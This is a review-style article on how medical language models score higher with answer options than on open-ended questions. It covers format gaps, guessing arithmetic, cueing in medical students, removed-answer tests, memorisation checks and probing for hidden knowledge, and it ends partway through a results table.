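# Open-ended versus candidate-based testing of medical language models: why accuracy differs and how the number of candidates matters

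## How a medical question becomes a choice among candidates

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer medical questions more accurately when they can choose from a list of possible answers than when they must write their own. Medical educators have seen a similar effect in students for decades. The effect matters for testing models because many of the best-known medical tests are multiple-choice, whereas a patient who types symptoms into a chatbot supplies no options. It also matters for designing diagnostic systems, because some developers have software draw up a list of candidate diagnoses, for example from the records of similar past patients, before the model decides.

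### One patient, four questions

An invented patient, a 38-year-old woman, has lost six kilograms in three months although she eats more than she used to. Her heart races, her hands tremble and she cannot bear warm rooms. Her thyroid gland is smooth, enlarged and painless, and her eyes have begun to bulge. A blood test shows too much thyroid hormone and almost none of the pituitary hormone that normally stimulates the gland. She has Graves' disease, in which antibodies make the thyroid produce too much hormone. An evaluator can present her case to a model in four ways.

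| Form | What follows the case | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "What is the most likely diagnosis?" | none |
| Exam options | The same question, with Graves' disease, subacute thyroiditis, phaeochromocytoma and panic disorder | 4 |
| Full label list | The same question, with every diagnosis in some catalogue | hundreds or thousands |
| Similar cases | The same question, with the diagnoses of the past patients most like her | often 10 to 100 |

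The candidate set is the list of possible answers shown to the model, and K is its size. The hypothesis space is the set of all answers the model could give under the format, and N is its size. With four exam options and one permitted answer, K and N are both four. If the model may select one or more of the four options, K is still four but N is fifteen.

In the open-ended format, the model gets only the question and must write the answer. This requires recall, which in this report means producing the correct answer without seeing it. The model must also decide how specific to be. This woman does have hyperthyroidism, but an examiner who wanted the cause would mark "hyperthyroidism" wrong.

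With the exam options, a model only has to recognise the correct answer. The three wrong options are called distractors. The hormone results rule out panic disorder and phaeochromocytoma (an adrenal tumour that also makes the heart race), so a model that would never have thought of Graves' disease can still narrow the options to two. Subacute thyroiditis, an inflammation that leaks thyroid hormone into the blood, is harder to rule out because it produces the same blood results. Only the painless gland and the eye signs count against it. It is a near-neighbour distractor, which the examiner chose because it resembles the correct answer. *DiagnosisArena* (2025), a test of diagnostic reasoning, takes its distractors from partly correct answers that models gave to the open-ended questions.

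With a full label list, the examiner no longer chooses the distractors. Hou and Hu (2026), in *TCM-DiagCommit*, built such a test from records of traditional Chinese medicine. In its longest version, the model is given all 148 syndromes used to classify the patients, always including the correct one, and must copy one label exactly. Blind guessing would succeed 0.7% of the time, compared with 10% in their ten-candidate versions and 25% with the woman's four exam options. A full list can also make the task harder by using a different name for a disease. The tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), the standard catalogue of diagnoses, lists Graves' disease under "thyrotoxicosis with diffuse goitre", so the model has to match the two names.

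In the similar-case form, the list is made without knowing the patient's diagnosis. In *MultiDx* (2026), a search program ranks past cases by how closely their text resembles the new one, and the model lists diseases based on the top few. If none of the retrieved patients had Graves' disease, the list may not include it. Developers differ on what the model may do when the right answer is missing. In *Risk Horizons* (2026), it could only rank the candidates the search supplied, typically about 100 each for diagnoses, procedures and medications. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025), models saw between 10 and 200 search results and could return an empty answer if none fitted.

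Coverage is the share of cases whose correct answer is in the candidate set. In *CausalOdyssey*, Chen (2026) retrieved a list of 30 rare diseases for each patient, using the patient's symptoms rather than similar cases. The correct diagnosis was missing from the list for 30% of patients, so coverage was 70%. To separate the search's failures from the model's, evaluators need two more figures. Selection accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right among those whose correct answer is in the candidate set. End-to-end accuracy is the share it gets right among all cases.

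All these lists are short compared with the classifications used in medicine. According to de Almeida and colleagues, ICD-10 has more than 14,000 classes, and its American billing version has about 72,000 codes according to *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025). Even the compact classification that family doctors use has about 1,300. If every answer were equally likely, it would take two yes-or-no questions to find one of four and nearly fourteen to find one of 14,000. This exaggerates the difference, since this woman's blood test alone rules out most of the 14,000. Still, whoever wrote the four options had already done a good part of the narrowing for the model.

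### Marking the answer

Marking is trivial when the model chooses among exam options. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) instructs the model to answer with only the option letter, which a program can check against a key. When the model chooses from a full list of candidates, the program compares labels instead. Hou and Hu count an answer from outside the list as a failure and do not try to interpret it.

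Grading free-text answers requires recognising different names for the same diagnosis, such as "Basedow's disease", the usual name for Graves' disease in much of Europe. Evaluators mostly use an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether the free-text answer matches the reference answer. Judges can err, and their verdicts depend on their instructions. In *DiagnosisArena*, the judge labels each answer identical, relevant or irrelevant, and only "identical" scores. If the reference answer were Graves' disease, "hyperthyroidism" would presumably earn nothing. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave their judge the original options without saying which was correct, and had it pick the one that the free-text answer described, allowing for synonyms. Under that rule, "hyperthyroidism" might well pass, because Graves' disease is the option it fits best.

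Other developers match the free-text answer to a catalogue entry before they mark it. In *H-DDx* (2025), a search finds 15 candidate ICD-10 names and a language model chooses one, so marking also becomes a choice among candidates. One method in *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025) counts the words the answer shares with each disease name and breaks ties by giving rare words more weight. Counting shared words alone cannot match "Graves' disease" to "thyrotoxicosis with diffuse goitre", because these two names for the same disease have no words in common.

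The format gap is a model's accuracy with candidates minus its open-ended accuracy on the same questions. It averaged about 20 percentage points across the seven models that Fang and colleagues tested.

Suppose the woman's heart tracing also shows atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that an overactive thyroid can cause. If the evaluator wants both diagnoses, the question is multi-label, meaning that it has more than one correct answer and the model must find them all. Label recall is the share of the correct answers that the model selects, so a model that selects only Graves' disease has a label recall of one half. A model that selects both diagnoses and adds panic disorder is over-selecting, or choosing more candidates than are correct. Under the exact-match rule that *MTCMB* (2025) applies to a multi-label diagnosis task, both models score zero. Some evaluators also ask the model how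 sure it is to measure calibration, which is how closely its stated or implied probabilities match how often its answers are correct.

### Why developers supply the options

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formalise the appeal of multiple choice in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let $A_Q$ be the set of all correct answers to a question $Q$, and $R$ the model's response. An open-ended answer is right if $R \in A_Q$. For the thyroid patient, $A_Q$ contains "Graves' disease", "Basedow's disease", "diffuse toxic goitre" and every sentence equivalent to one of these, which is too many to list. In multiple choice, the model receives $Q$ with one correct answer $a$ and $n$ distractors, or $K = n + 1$ candidates in total, and is right only if $R = a$. Grading then requires a single comparison instead of an open-ended search. Chandak and colleagues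 object that this changes the task from generating a correct answer to separating it from wrong ones.

The synonym problem is large in medicine. The thesaurus that de Almeida and colleagues searched holds 73,563 expressions for those 1,300 or so family-medicine categories, more than fifty for each. Differences in level of detail cause as much trouble as differences in wording. In early trials for *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a model wrote "Hypertension in the setting of atrial fibrillation" where the human reference was "Hypertension", so the developers made models choose from a list of 25 diagnoses. The list makes answers possible to mark by setting in advance how specific a diagnosis the model needs to know. For Graves' disease, the nearest entry is "Thyroid Disease".

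The older reason for using multiple choice was cost. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace the format to a 1914 reading test and attribute its spread to automatic marking. Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*, cites a study of university-entrance exams in which marking the open-ended items cost 300 times as much as marking the multiple-choice ones. This argument is now much weaker for language models. Chandak and colleagues found that a benchmark marked by a model costs no more to run than a multiple-choice one.

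When answers are letters or fixed labels, every laboratory can mark every model by the same rule, which makes scores comparable. It is less clear whether the models would rank in the same order under a different format. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a set of questions about hospital discharge summaries, the multiple-choice and open-ended scores of 23 models correlated at about 0.95 on questions of content. On other benchmarks, Chandak and colleagues found that several models changed rank when free answers were marked instead. These findings are compatible, because models with similar scores can swap places even when the correlation across all 23 is high.

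### The same problem in medical students

Medical educators call the effect of answer options on a student's response "cueing". In *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023) describe positive cueing as when a student misses a question in written form but gets it right with options, and negative cueing as when a tempting distractor draws a student away from an answer they could have written. They randomized 375 Dutch students to take either the written or the multiple-choice questions first. On the half they took first, students averaged 57.0% on written questions and 71.2% on multiple-choice questions in one course, and 51.6% and 70.0% in the other. Among those who wrote first, the typical student showed positive cueing on about a fifth of the questions, though some of that must be lucky guessing, which the design could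 not isolate. Seeing the options also raised later written scores. In the first course, students who had already done the multiple-choice half scored 72.3% on the written half, compared with 57.0% for those who wrote first.

Hift reviewed the literature and concluded that the two formats measure essentially the same thing, and that medical schools should consider dropping open-ended questions from final written exams. But his argument is about telling stronger students from weaker ones, and a format can do that well even if it raises everyone's marks.

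A long-menu question requires the student to think of an answer before seeing any options, but a computer can still mark it. The student starts typing into an empty box, the computer shows matching entries from a long hidden list, and the student confirms one. The list can be as long as the whole International Classification of Diseases (Cerutti, Blondon and Galetto, 2016, *Long-menu questions in computer-based assessments*).

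Rotthoff, Baehring and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison between Long-Menu and Open-Ended Questions in computerized medical assessments*, tested long menus against free-text answers in a real exam. They randomized 146 fourth-year students, 142 of whom took the exam, and gave everyone the same 25 questions about seven invented patients. For nine of the questions, one group chose from a menu of more than 500 terms and the other typed an answer. The long-menu group got 73.3% of the nine right and the free-text group 73.5%, in about the same time. As a safeguard, the long-menu group could also type an answer. In 20 of that group's 630 answers, the menu choice was wrong but the typed answer was right. The term was missing from the menu in only one of these cases, and most of the others look like slips with an unfamiliar tool. The results show no sign that the long menu helped, though they cover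 only nine questions from two specialties.

Cerutti, Stollar and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of long-menu and single-best-answer multiple choice questions*, randomized students between the two formats on 88 identically worded questions. Students scored 71.5% with long menus and 77.8% with ordinary options, usually five. More than half of the wrong answers they picked from the long menus were not offered in the ordinary version, so the short list kept students from mistakes they would otherwise have made.

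The long-menu result does not apply directly to models, because a student sees only the entries that match what they have typed, while a model with 148 labels in its prompt has the whole list available when it answers. A closer counterpart is the method in *H-DDx*, where the model writes a free-text answer and a second program matches it to a catalogue.

### Four readings of the gap

Researchers explain the difference between the formats in four ways. The first is that the options inflate the score, because a model can eliminate some, guess, or exploit the make-up of the list without having the knowledge the question was meant to test. The second is that the options act as cues, helping a model retrieve knowledge it has but cannot recall without them. The third is that models are weak at choosing, and may pick a wrong answer even when the correct one is listed. The fourth is that a system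 may fairly narrow the candidates itself, since a list it draws from similar past cases, without access to the answer, is part of its diagnostic method.

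## The view that supplied options inflate the score

On this view, a model answers some questions correctly only because it is given a list of options. Showing that scores fall without the options is easy, but how concerning the higher score is depends on how models use the options, which is harder to establish. A model might use medical knowledge to check four diagnoses against the blood results and reject three, or it might get the same mark using only a learned habit of choosing the longest option.

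### Scores with the options hidden

The simplest way to test this view is to ask the same models the same questions twice, hiding the options the second time. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) did this in *From Small to Large* with twelve models and 2,576 questions from three collections: MedQA, from the US medical licensing exam; MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams; and MedBullets, a bank of practice cases for the US boards. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options. The smallest drop was 23.9 points, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The largest were 37.6 and 40.0 points, for the two sizes of MedGemma, a Google model specialised for medicine.

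Fang and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 76.9% to 57.0%, with seven models and 1,035 diagnostic cases. The models received each case in pieces over several turns, with the question at the end. The cases came from the same three collections and from two dermatology sets, one taken from public teaching material and one written by dermatologists.

| Study | Questions | With options | Open-ended | Format gap (points) |
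|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | MedQA | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 |
| | MedMCQA | 76.3% | 40.7% | 35.6 |
| | MedBullets | 78.0% | 49.6% | 28.4 |
| Fang and colleagues | MedQA | 73.7% | 55.8% | 17.9 |
| | MedMCQA | 85.7% | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| | MedBullets | 63.1% | 39.3% | 23.8 |
| | Dermatology, public | 79.7% | 44.3% | 35.4 |
| | Dermatology, written by specialists | 86.9% | 62.2% | 24.7 |

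MedMCQA shows the largest gap in one study and the smallest in the other, most likely because the studies chose different questions. Fang and colleagues used only the 174 that ask for a diagnosis, while Nananukul and Kejriwal sampled 1,000 on any subject, including some that make little sense without their options ("In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is"). The format gap therefore varies across medical tests, and even between samples from the same exam. It varies even more between individual models. On the public dermatology cases, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 79% with options and 25% without. On the specialist-written cases, GPT-5-mini scored 100% with options and 84.8% without.

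The most dramatic increase comes from *DiagnosisArena*, which has 1,113 cases drawn from case reports in leading medical journals. Baichuan-M1-14B, a fairly small medical model, diagnosed fewer than 10% of them without options and 58.31% with four. This comparison is unfair because the developers had excluded every case that Baichuan-M1, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o solved in either of two attempts, which made a high open-ended score for Baichuan very unlikely. OpenAI's o1 was not used in that filter, and its accuracy rose from 31.09% to 61.90% with options. Even this gain may understate the effect of ordinary options, because most of the distractors were close but incorrect diagnoses that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had produced themselves.

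Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that training on medical data makes models rely more on the options, since the two MedGemma models lost the most accuracy without them. Their usage records suggest another explanation. With options, MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write) per question, for the prompt and answer together. Without options it used about 180, which leaves room for little beyond the question and a bare reply. MedGemma 4B's usage fell almost as sharply. Qwen 3.5 9B, which had the third-largest drop in accuracy, went from about 5,700 tokens to about 530. No other model's usage fell by more than a factor of five. (The multiple-choice count includes 500 questions from a fourth collection with longer texts, but these cannot account for a ninefold fall.) So the three models that lost the most accuracy also cut their written reasoning the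 most. Perhaps a list of options prompts a model to discuss each one, or perhaps the models ran with different settings in the two formats. Either way, part of their drop in accuracy may come from reasoning less. Fang and colleagues' results do not support the medical-training explanation either. On MedQA, their four medical models lost about 15 points on average, while their three general models lost about 21.

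The options also make small models look closer to large ones. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's six pairs of models from the same provider, the larger model led by 10.1 percentage points with options and 13.4 without them, and the lead widened in every pair. Some of this is a ceiling effect, since the large models score near 90% with options. The widening disappears when the lead is measured in odds instead of percentage points.

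### How much guessing explains

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $p$ of the questions and guesses blindly among $K$ options on the rest. Its accuracy with options is

$$A = p + \frac{1-p}{K}.$$

If the open-ended score measures what the model knows, then $p = 0.509$ for the twelve models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested. With four options, the formula gives $0.509 + 0.491/4 = 0.632$, or 63.2%, but the models scored 82.3%. Guessing therefore accounts for 12 of the 31 points between the open-ended and four-option scores, and the other 19 must have another cause.

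The formula also works backwards. To reach 82.3%, a model must pick correctly on a share $s$ of the questions it could not answer unaided, where

$$s = \frac{A-p}{1-p} = \frac{0.823-0.509}{0.491} \approx 0.64.$$

Random guessing would be correct 64% of the time if there were $1/0.64 \approx 1.6$ options. The models therefore perform as if they had eliminated more than two of the four options and guessed among the rest.

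This assumes that a model given options still correctly answers every question it could answer without them. Options sometimes mislead a model into dropping a correct answer, and then $s$ must be even higher. If options caused the model to miss one in twenty of the questions it could answer unaided, it would need to pick correctly on 69% of the questions it could not answer unaided.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to other results, assuming four options throughout. The last column, $s$, is the share of failed questions that a model answers correctly because it is given options.

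| Model or average | Open-ended | Guessing predicts | With options | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nananukul and Kejriwal, twelve models | 50.9% | 63.2% | 82.3% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, same questions | 65.9% | 74.4% | 89.8% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same questions | 30.1% | 47.6% | 62.8% | 47% |
| Fang and colleagues, seven models | 57.0% | 67.8% | 76.9% | 46% |
| o1 on *DiagnosisArena* | 31.1% | 48.3% | 61.9% | 45% |

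GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest format gap of the twelve models, and Llama 3.1 8B had one of the larger ones. Luna's gap was small only because it had failed fewer questions without the options, and it made much better use of the options on those questions than Llama did. Random guessing would get a quarter of the failed questions right for any model. The number of correct answers beyond that quarter rises with the model's general ability, which suggests that they depend on some kind of skill.

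### Striking out options and checking them

Elimination is the obvious way options could inflate the score. A model that can only rule out two of the thyroid patient's four options has an even chance of guessing correctly between the other two. If models could always get down to two options on the questions they failed, the twelve-model average would be $0.509 + 0.491/2$, or 75.5%. To reach 82.3%, they would have to get down to one option on about 28% of the failed questions and to two on the rest.

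Elimination should work badly when every distractor closely resembles the answer, and the *DiagnosisArena* figures fit that. When given the options, o1 correctly answered only 45% of the cases it had failed without them, and some of the distractors came from its own wrong answers. Baichuan-M1, whose answers were not used as distractors, correctly answered at least 54% of the cases it had failed. The two models failed different cases, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

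Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a more telling pattern while studying something else. In *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, they turned neurosurgery board questions into conversations in which GPT-4o had to gather the facts itself. On the 218 questions that did not depend on an image, GPT-4o could talk only to a simulated patient in one condition and could also request examination findings and test results in another.

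| What GPT-4o had to work with | With options | Open-ended | Format gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full written case | 89.0% | 78.4% | 10.6 |
| Conversation with the patient only | 60.9% | 30.3% | 30.6 |
| Conversation plus findings and test results | 67.4% | 61.8% | 5.6 |

Nearly three-quarters of these questions contained objective findings, but in the patient-only conversations GPT-4o asked about them in fewer than a third of cases. Without them, its open-ended accuracy fell sharply to 30.3%, while its multiple-choice accuracy was about twice that. Guessing among the four options on the questions it missed would have raised accuracy to only 47.7%. A patient's own account is often enough to rule out two of four diagnoses, even when it is not enough to suggest the right one unprompted. The options therefore made up for evidence that GPT-4o had not collected, which strongly inflates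 the score as a measure of how a chatbot would manage a real consultation.

A model might also skip elimination and test each option against the case separately. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough. The study covered 23 models on 15 medical datasets and required an immediate decision, with no written reasoning. One variant replaced the usual choice with a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate ("Is appendicitis the correct diagnosis?") and took the candidate with the highest probability of "yes". Accuracy barely changed for the two versions of Jev, a model that scores listed answers instead of writing text. It fell by 2.8 points for Gemma4-31B-IT and 3.8 for Qwen3.8-27B, both general-purpose models, and by 6.2 for the medical model Baichuan-M3.

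The models therefore kept most of their score when they judged the candidates one at a time, but their individual answers changed more than their averages did. Qwen3.8-27B changed its decision on 17% of items and Baichuan-M3 on 34%, so judging options separately is a different process from choosing among them, even when the scores are similar. The program still had to compare the "yes" probabilities at the end.

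Both elimination and checking draw on medical knowledge. To reject phaeochromocytoma for the right reason, a model has to know what the tumour does to the body. The complaint against the multiple-choice score is only that someone else thought of Graves' disease and put it on the list. Nananukul and Kejriwal say that a substantial part of the score reflects an ability to use the choices instead of medical knowledge, but using the choices can itself require medical knowledge. They also allow that a model may recognise the answer once it appears, in which case the missing 31 points would reflect a failure to recall what the model knows.

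### Cues in the options themselves

Someone who knows no medicine can also sometimes pick the correct option from its wording. It may be longer, more carefully qualified, or the only one that repeats a word from the question. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could score using such cues, with an exam on a fictional organ, the Glianorex. A physician invented the organ and outlined its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the outline into a textbook of about 35,000 words and then wrote four-option exam questions from it, 488 in all. The models under test never saw the textbooks.

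The models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who answered 100 of the questions scored 27% each, about what guessing would produce, and said they had mostly guessed.

Since nobody could know these answers, $p$ is zero and the whole 63.8% counts as rescue. The guessing formula gives almost the same rate, 64%, for Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models on real exams. The models and questions differ, so the match does not show that the same thing happens in both cases. But it does remove one objection to the inflation view, that such a high rescue rate must reflect some knowledge of the subject.

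How much of this applies to real exams depends on who writes the questions. Language models both wrote and answered the Glianorex questions, and a model may easily spot the kind of answer that another model would present as convincing. The physicians saw the same options but could not exploit them. Board examiners edit their questions to remove giveaways, so their options probably reveal less. Griot and colleagues randomly shuffled the options, so a bias towards one position cannot explain the high scores. When they examined how one model, DeepSeek-V3, reached its answers, they found that it used shallow cues, test-taking strategies and invented medical reasoning.

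They also point to evidence that training on exam questions raises scores more than training on medical text. Meerkat-7B, which its developers trained on synthetic multiple-choice questions, beat its base model on medical benchmarks by 18.6%. Meditron-7B gained only 4% from training on a much larger body of clinical text. Some of Meerkat's questions came from textbooks, so it will have learned medicine as well as exam technique, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

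### Remembering the question

The exams in these studies are public and widely copied online, so a model may have been trained on the same questions and answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this by showing each model only the four options and asking it to write the question they belonged to. An LLM judge then decided whether the generated question tested the same thing as the original. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded on 26.8% of questions and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, on 9.3%. Models that reconstructed more questions also scored higher on the exam, with a correlation of 0.87.

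The researchers' follow-up checks largely undermine the interpretation of this result as large-scale memorisation. Models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with options and 14.5 points without, which had also seemed to support that interpretation.

Two runs of another language model examined 120 successful reconstructions. Both judged that 107 of the 120 could be inferred from the options and standard textbook associations, and neither found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. For example, anyone shown Graves' disease, subacute thyroiditis, phaeochromocytoma and panic disorder could guess, without having seen the question, that it describes a patient with a racing heart and a tremor. However, this is a weak test of whether the model remembered the original, because the prompt had asked for a minimal question with no invented patient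 details, so a model that did remember the details had little reason to include them.

A second check tested directly whether the models could reproduce the questions' wording. Each model received the first half of each of 180 questions and had to complete it, either with the name of the dataset or without it. Naming the dataset made no difference to how closely the completions matched the originals, and near-verbatim completions were rare, with 10 out of 2,160 when the dataset was named and 4 when it was not.

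Reconstruction and accuracy are also linked because some questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer, not because memorizing a question helps a model answer it. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly (odds ratio 1.07).

Memorising some questions would not necessarily widen a model's format gap, because a remembered answer helps in both formats. The gap was smaller on the questions that models could reconstruct, at 25.5 points (88.4% with options and 62.9% without), compared with 32.6 points on the others (81.0% and 48.4%). This is partly because models failed fewer of the reconstructable questions without options, which left less room for improvement. Supplying options reduced failures by 69% in the reconstructable group and 63% in the rest, so familiarity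 makes little difference on this measure either. *DiagnosisArena* tested for memorisation by comparing accuracy on case reports from different years, and found no clear trend over a decade.

Memory of specific test items seems to explain only a small part of the gap, although a model may have learned to link a typical case with its usual answer without retaining the text. The reconstruction test best measured how much a model can infer about a question from its four options, and that result is itself evidence for the inflation view.

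### Taking the correct option away

A model that works out the diagnosis first and then looks for it in the list should detect when it is missing, while a model that only looks for the most plausible option will pick a wrong one. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked each altered question, they kept the 68 for which this was now the right answer.

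All six models scored lower. The smallest drops were in the two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 (from 92.65% to 83.82%) and o3-mini (from 95.59% to 79.41%). Llama-3.3-70B fell furthest, from 80.88% to 42.65%, and the other three lost between 26 and 37 points. The individual figures are rough because the test had only 68 questions, so DeepSeek-R1's drop of 8.8 points amounts to six questions.

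Du and colleagues repeated the test in October 2026 on a much larger scale, with 2,382 items that each had one accepted answer. Accuracy fell for 21 of their 23 models. D3-27B, the most accurate model in the study overall, fell from 82.5% to 67.0%, and Baichuan-M3 from 72.1% to 51.1%. When the correct answer was removed from items a model had originally answered correctly, D3-27B chose "none of the above" on 70% of them, and Qwen3.6-27B, the best of the leading models on this measure, on 74%. On the rest, both models switched from the right diagnosis to a wrong one.

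This is good evidence that many correct answers are comparative. The model picks Graves' disease because it fits better than the alternatives, without establishing that the patient has it. However, these answers were made without lengthy reasoning, which Bedi and colleagues' results suggest helps.

The test makes the drops look worse than they are, because people also find such questions harder. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of students whose average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. In the paper's own experiment, which gave 28 models general exam questions instead of medical ones, scores fell by 30–50% when "none of the above" was correct but changed little when it was a wrong option. Scores fell least in mathematics, and Tam and colleagues think this is because a model can calculate the answer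 before comparing it with the options. A diagnosis can rarely be worked out this way.

They also showed that the score depends heavily on how readily a model chooses "none". When they trained a small Llama model on questions of this kind, its accuracy with the answer removed rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%, so it had apparently learned no new facts. It had become more likely to choose "none", which lowered its accuracy from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where "none" was a wrong option. The wording of the option also affected the score. A model of the same size without this training scored 32.3% with "None of the above" but 13.4% with "Answer not found". A model that can produce the right diagnosis can therefore still fail a removed-answer test if it has learned from thousands of exam questions that one of the listed diseases is always right.

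### Whether doctors lose accuracy too

If doctors also do worse without options, a drop in a model's score is weaker evidence of a weakness specific to models. Sangwon and colleagues had ten neurosurgery residents work through eight of the conversational cases, four with options and four without. On the text cases, the residents got 45% right with options and 80% without. On the image cases, they got 65% right with options and 60% without. At face value, the residents did better overall without options (70%) than with them (55%).

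These percentages are weak evidence because each rests on two questions, and the questions with options appear to have been different from those without. The text questions with options may have been harder, since GPT-4o also did worse on them (33.3%) than on the text questions without options (46.7%). All the residents said that the cases felt more difficult without options. The study does show that the residents outperformed GPT-4o on the open-ended cases, with 70% correct against 28.3%. With options, the two performed about equally.

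Medical students are a cleaner comparison, and they clearly benefit from options too. By the guessing formula, options turned 33% of failures into correct answers in one of van Wijk and colleagues' two courses and 38% in the other. The figure was 64% for Nananukul and Kejriwal's models and 46% for Fang and colleagues'. Models seem to benefit more from options than students do, but the comparison is loose because the exams differ.

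The effect of supplied options complicates the common claim that models have overtaken doctors on medical exams. Nananukul and Kejriwal compare models with an expert score of 87% on MedQA, measured with options. Their two best models both scored 94.7% with options, but without them the better of the two scored 76.5%. They give no open-ended score for experts, so it is unclear whether the models would still be ahead if neither group had options.

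## The view that models know the answer but cannot recall it

A model that picks Graves' disease from four options but writes "subacute thyroiditis" without them may still have learned what it needs to diagnose Graves' disease. On this view, the knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, but the model fails to retrieve it without the options as a reminder. The open-ended score therefore understates what the model knows. People have the same trouble when they cannot recall a name but recognise it as soon as someone says it.

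The 31-point gap that Nananukul and Kejriwal measured fits this view and the inflation view equally well. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence that a model holds a fact it failed to produce. A correct choice among four options isn't enough, because researchers disagree about whether it shows that the model holds the fact. Most studies that look for stronger evidence test general knowledge, such as who wrote a book or founded a band.

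### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how a model ranks possible answers. For a question $q$, let $C$ be the set of correct answers in all their wordings, and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method $S$ uses information from the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the answer is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

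$$\kappa(q) = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in C}\,\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the correct answer ranks above the wrong one and 0 otherwise. Full knowledge of the answer is defined as $\kappa = 1$, which means the model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

The result depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities the model assigns to text, such as its probability of generating an answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal methods may also use the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce its output. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher $\kappa$ than every external one.

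They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, each asking for a spouse, a manufacturer, a record label or an author. The procedure for each question was:

1. The model gave its preferred answer, then 1,000 more that the researchers sampled at random according to the model's own probabilities.
2. An LLM judge marked each answer as correct or wrong.
3. If the reference answer had not come up, as happened on 64% of questions, the researchers added it by hand.
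4. A probe scored every answer. This is a simple classifier that they had trained, on other questions, to predict from the activations whether an answer is correct.
5. They calculated $\kappa$ from the probe's scores and from each external method.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. It never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's probability of generating each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, its true-or-false judgement did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

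The probe also beat every external method on average, for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its $\kappa$ was 40% higher than the best external method's, though the advantage ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

On 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On some of these, making up 9% of all questions, the probe still scored the hand-added reference answer above every wrong one. The share falls to 7.2% if the model's probability of generating the reference answer must also be below 1%.

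These cases are hard to explain as guessing, because the true answer had to rank above every wrong answer the model produced. But they make up only 9 out of 56, or about one in six, of the questions that the models never got right. On the rest, at least one wrong answer outranked the true one. Gekhman and colleagues tried only a simple probe, and a better one might find more knowledge. Their result shows that a model can hold a fact it almost never produces, but most of its failures on these obscure facts still look like ignorance or partial knowledge.

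Knowledge that only a probe can detect would not help a model taking an exam, and a model sometimes chooses the wrong option even when its internal signals are correct. The true-or-false score is more relevant to exams because it comes from the model's ordinary output. It ranked answers better than either measure of generation probability in every setting, so these models could judge some answers that they were unlikely to write.

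### Facts that are encoded but not recalled

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test whether a model can reproduce a fact in the setting where it probably learned it. Their method doesn't use probes, so it also works on commercial models whose activations are secret. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the band Love and Money.

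To test whether a model has encoded this fact, they show it the passage leading up to Paterson's name, usually about 100 words, and have it either continue the sentence or answer a question about the missing name. The fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either task. To test whether the model knows the fact, they remove the passage and ask two direct questions ("who was the bassist?") and two reverse ones ("which band did Paterson form?"). The model must pass all four. It attempts each question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It takes the encoding tests without thinking (written reasoning before the answer) and the knowledge tests both with and without it.

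| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
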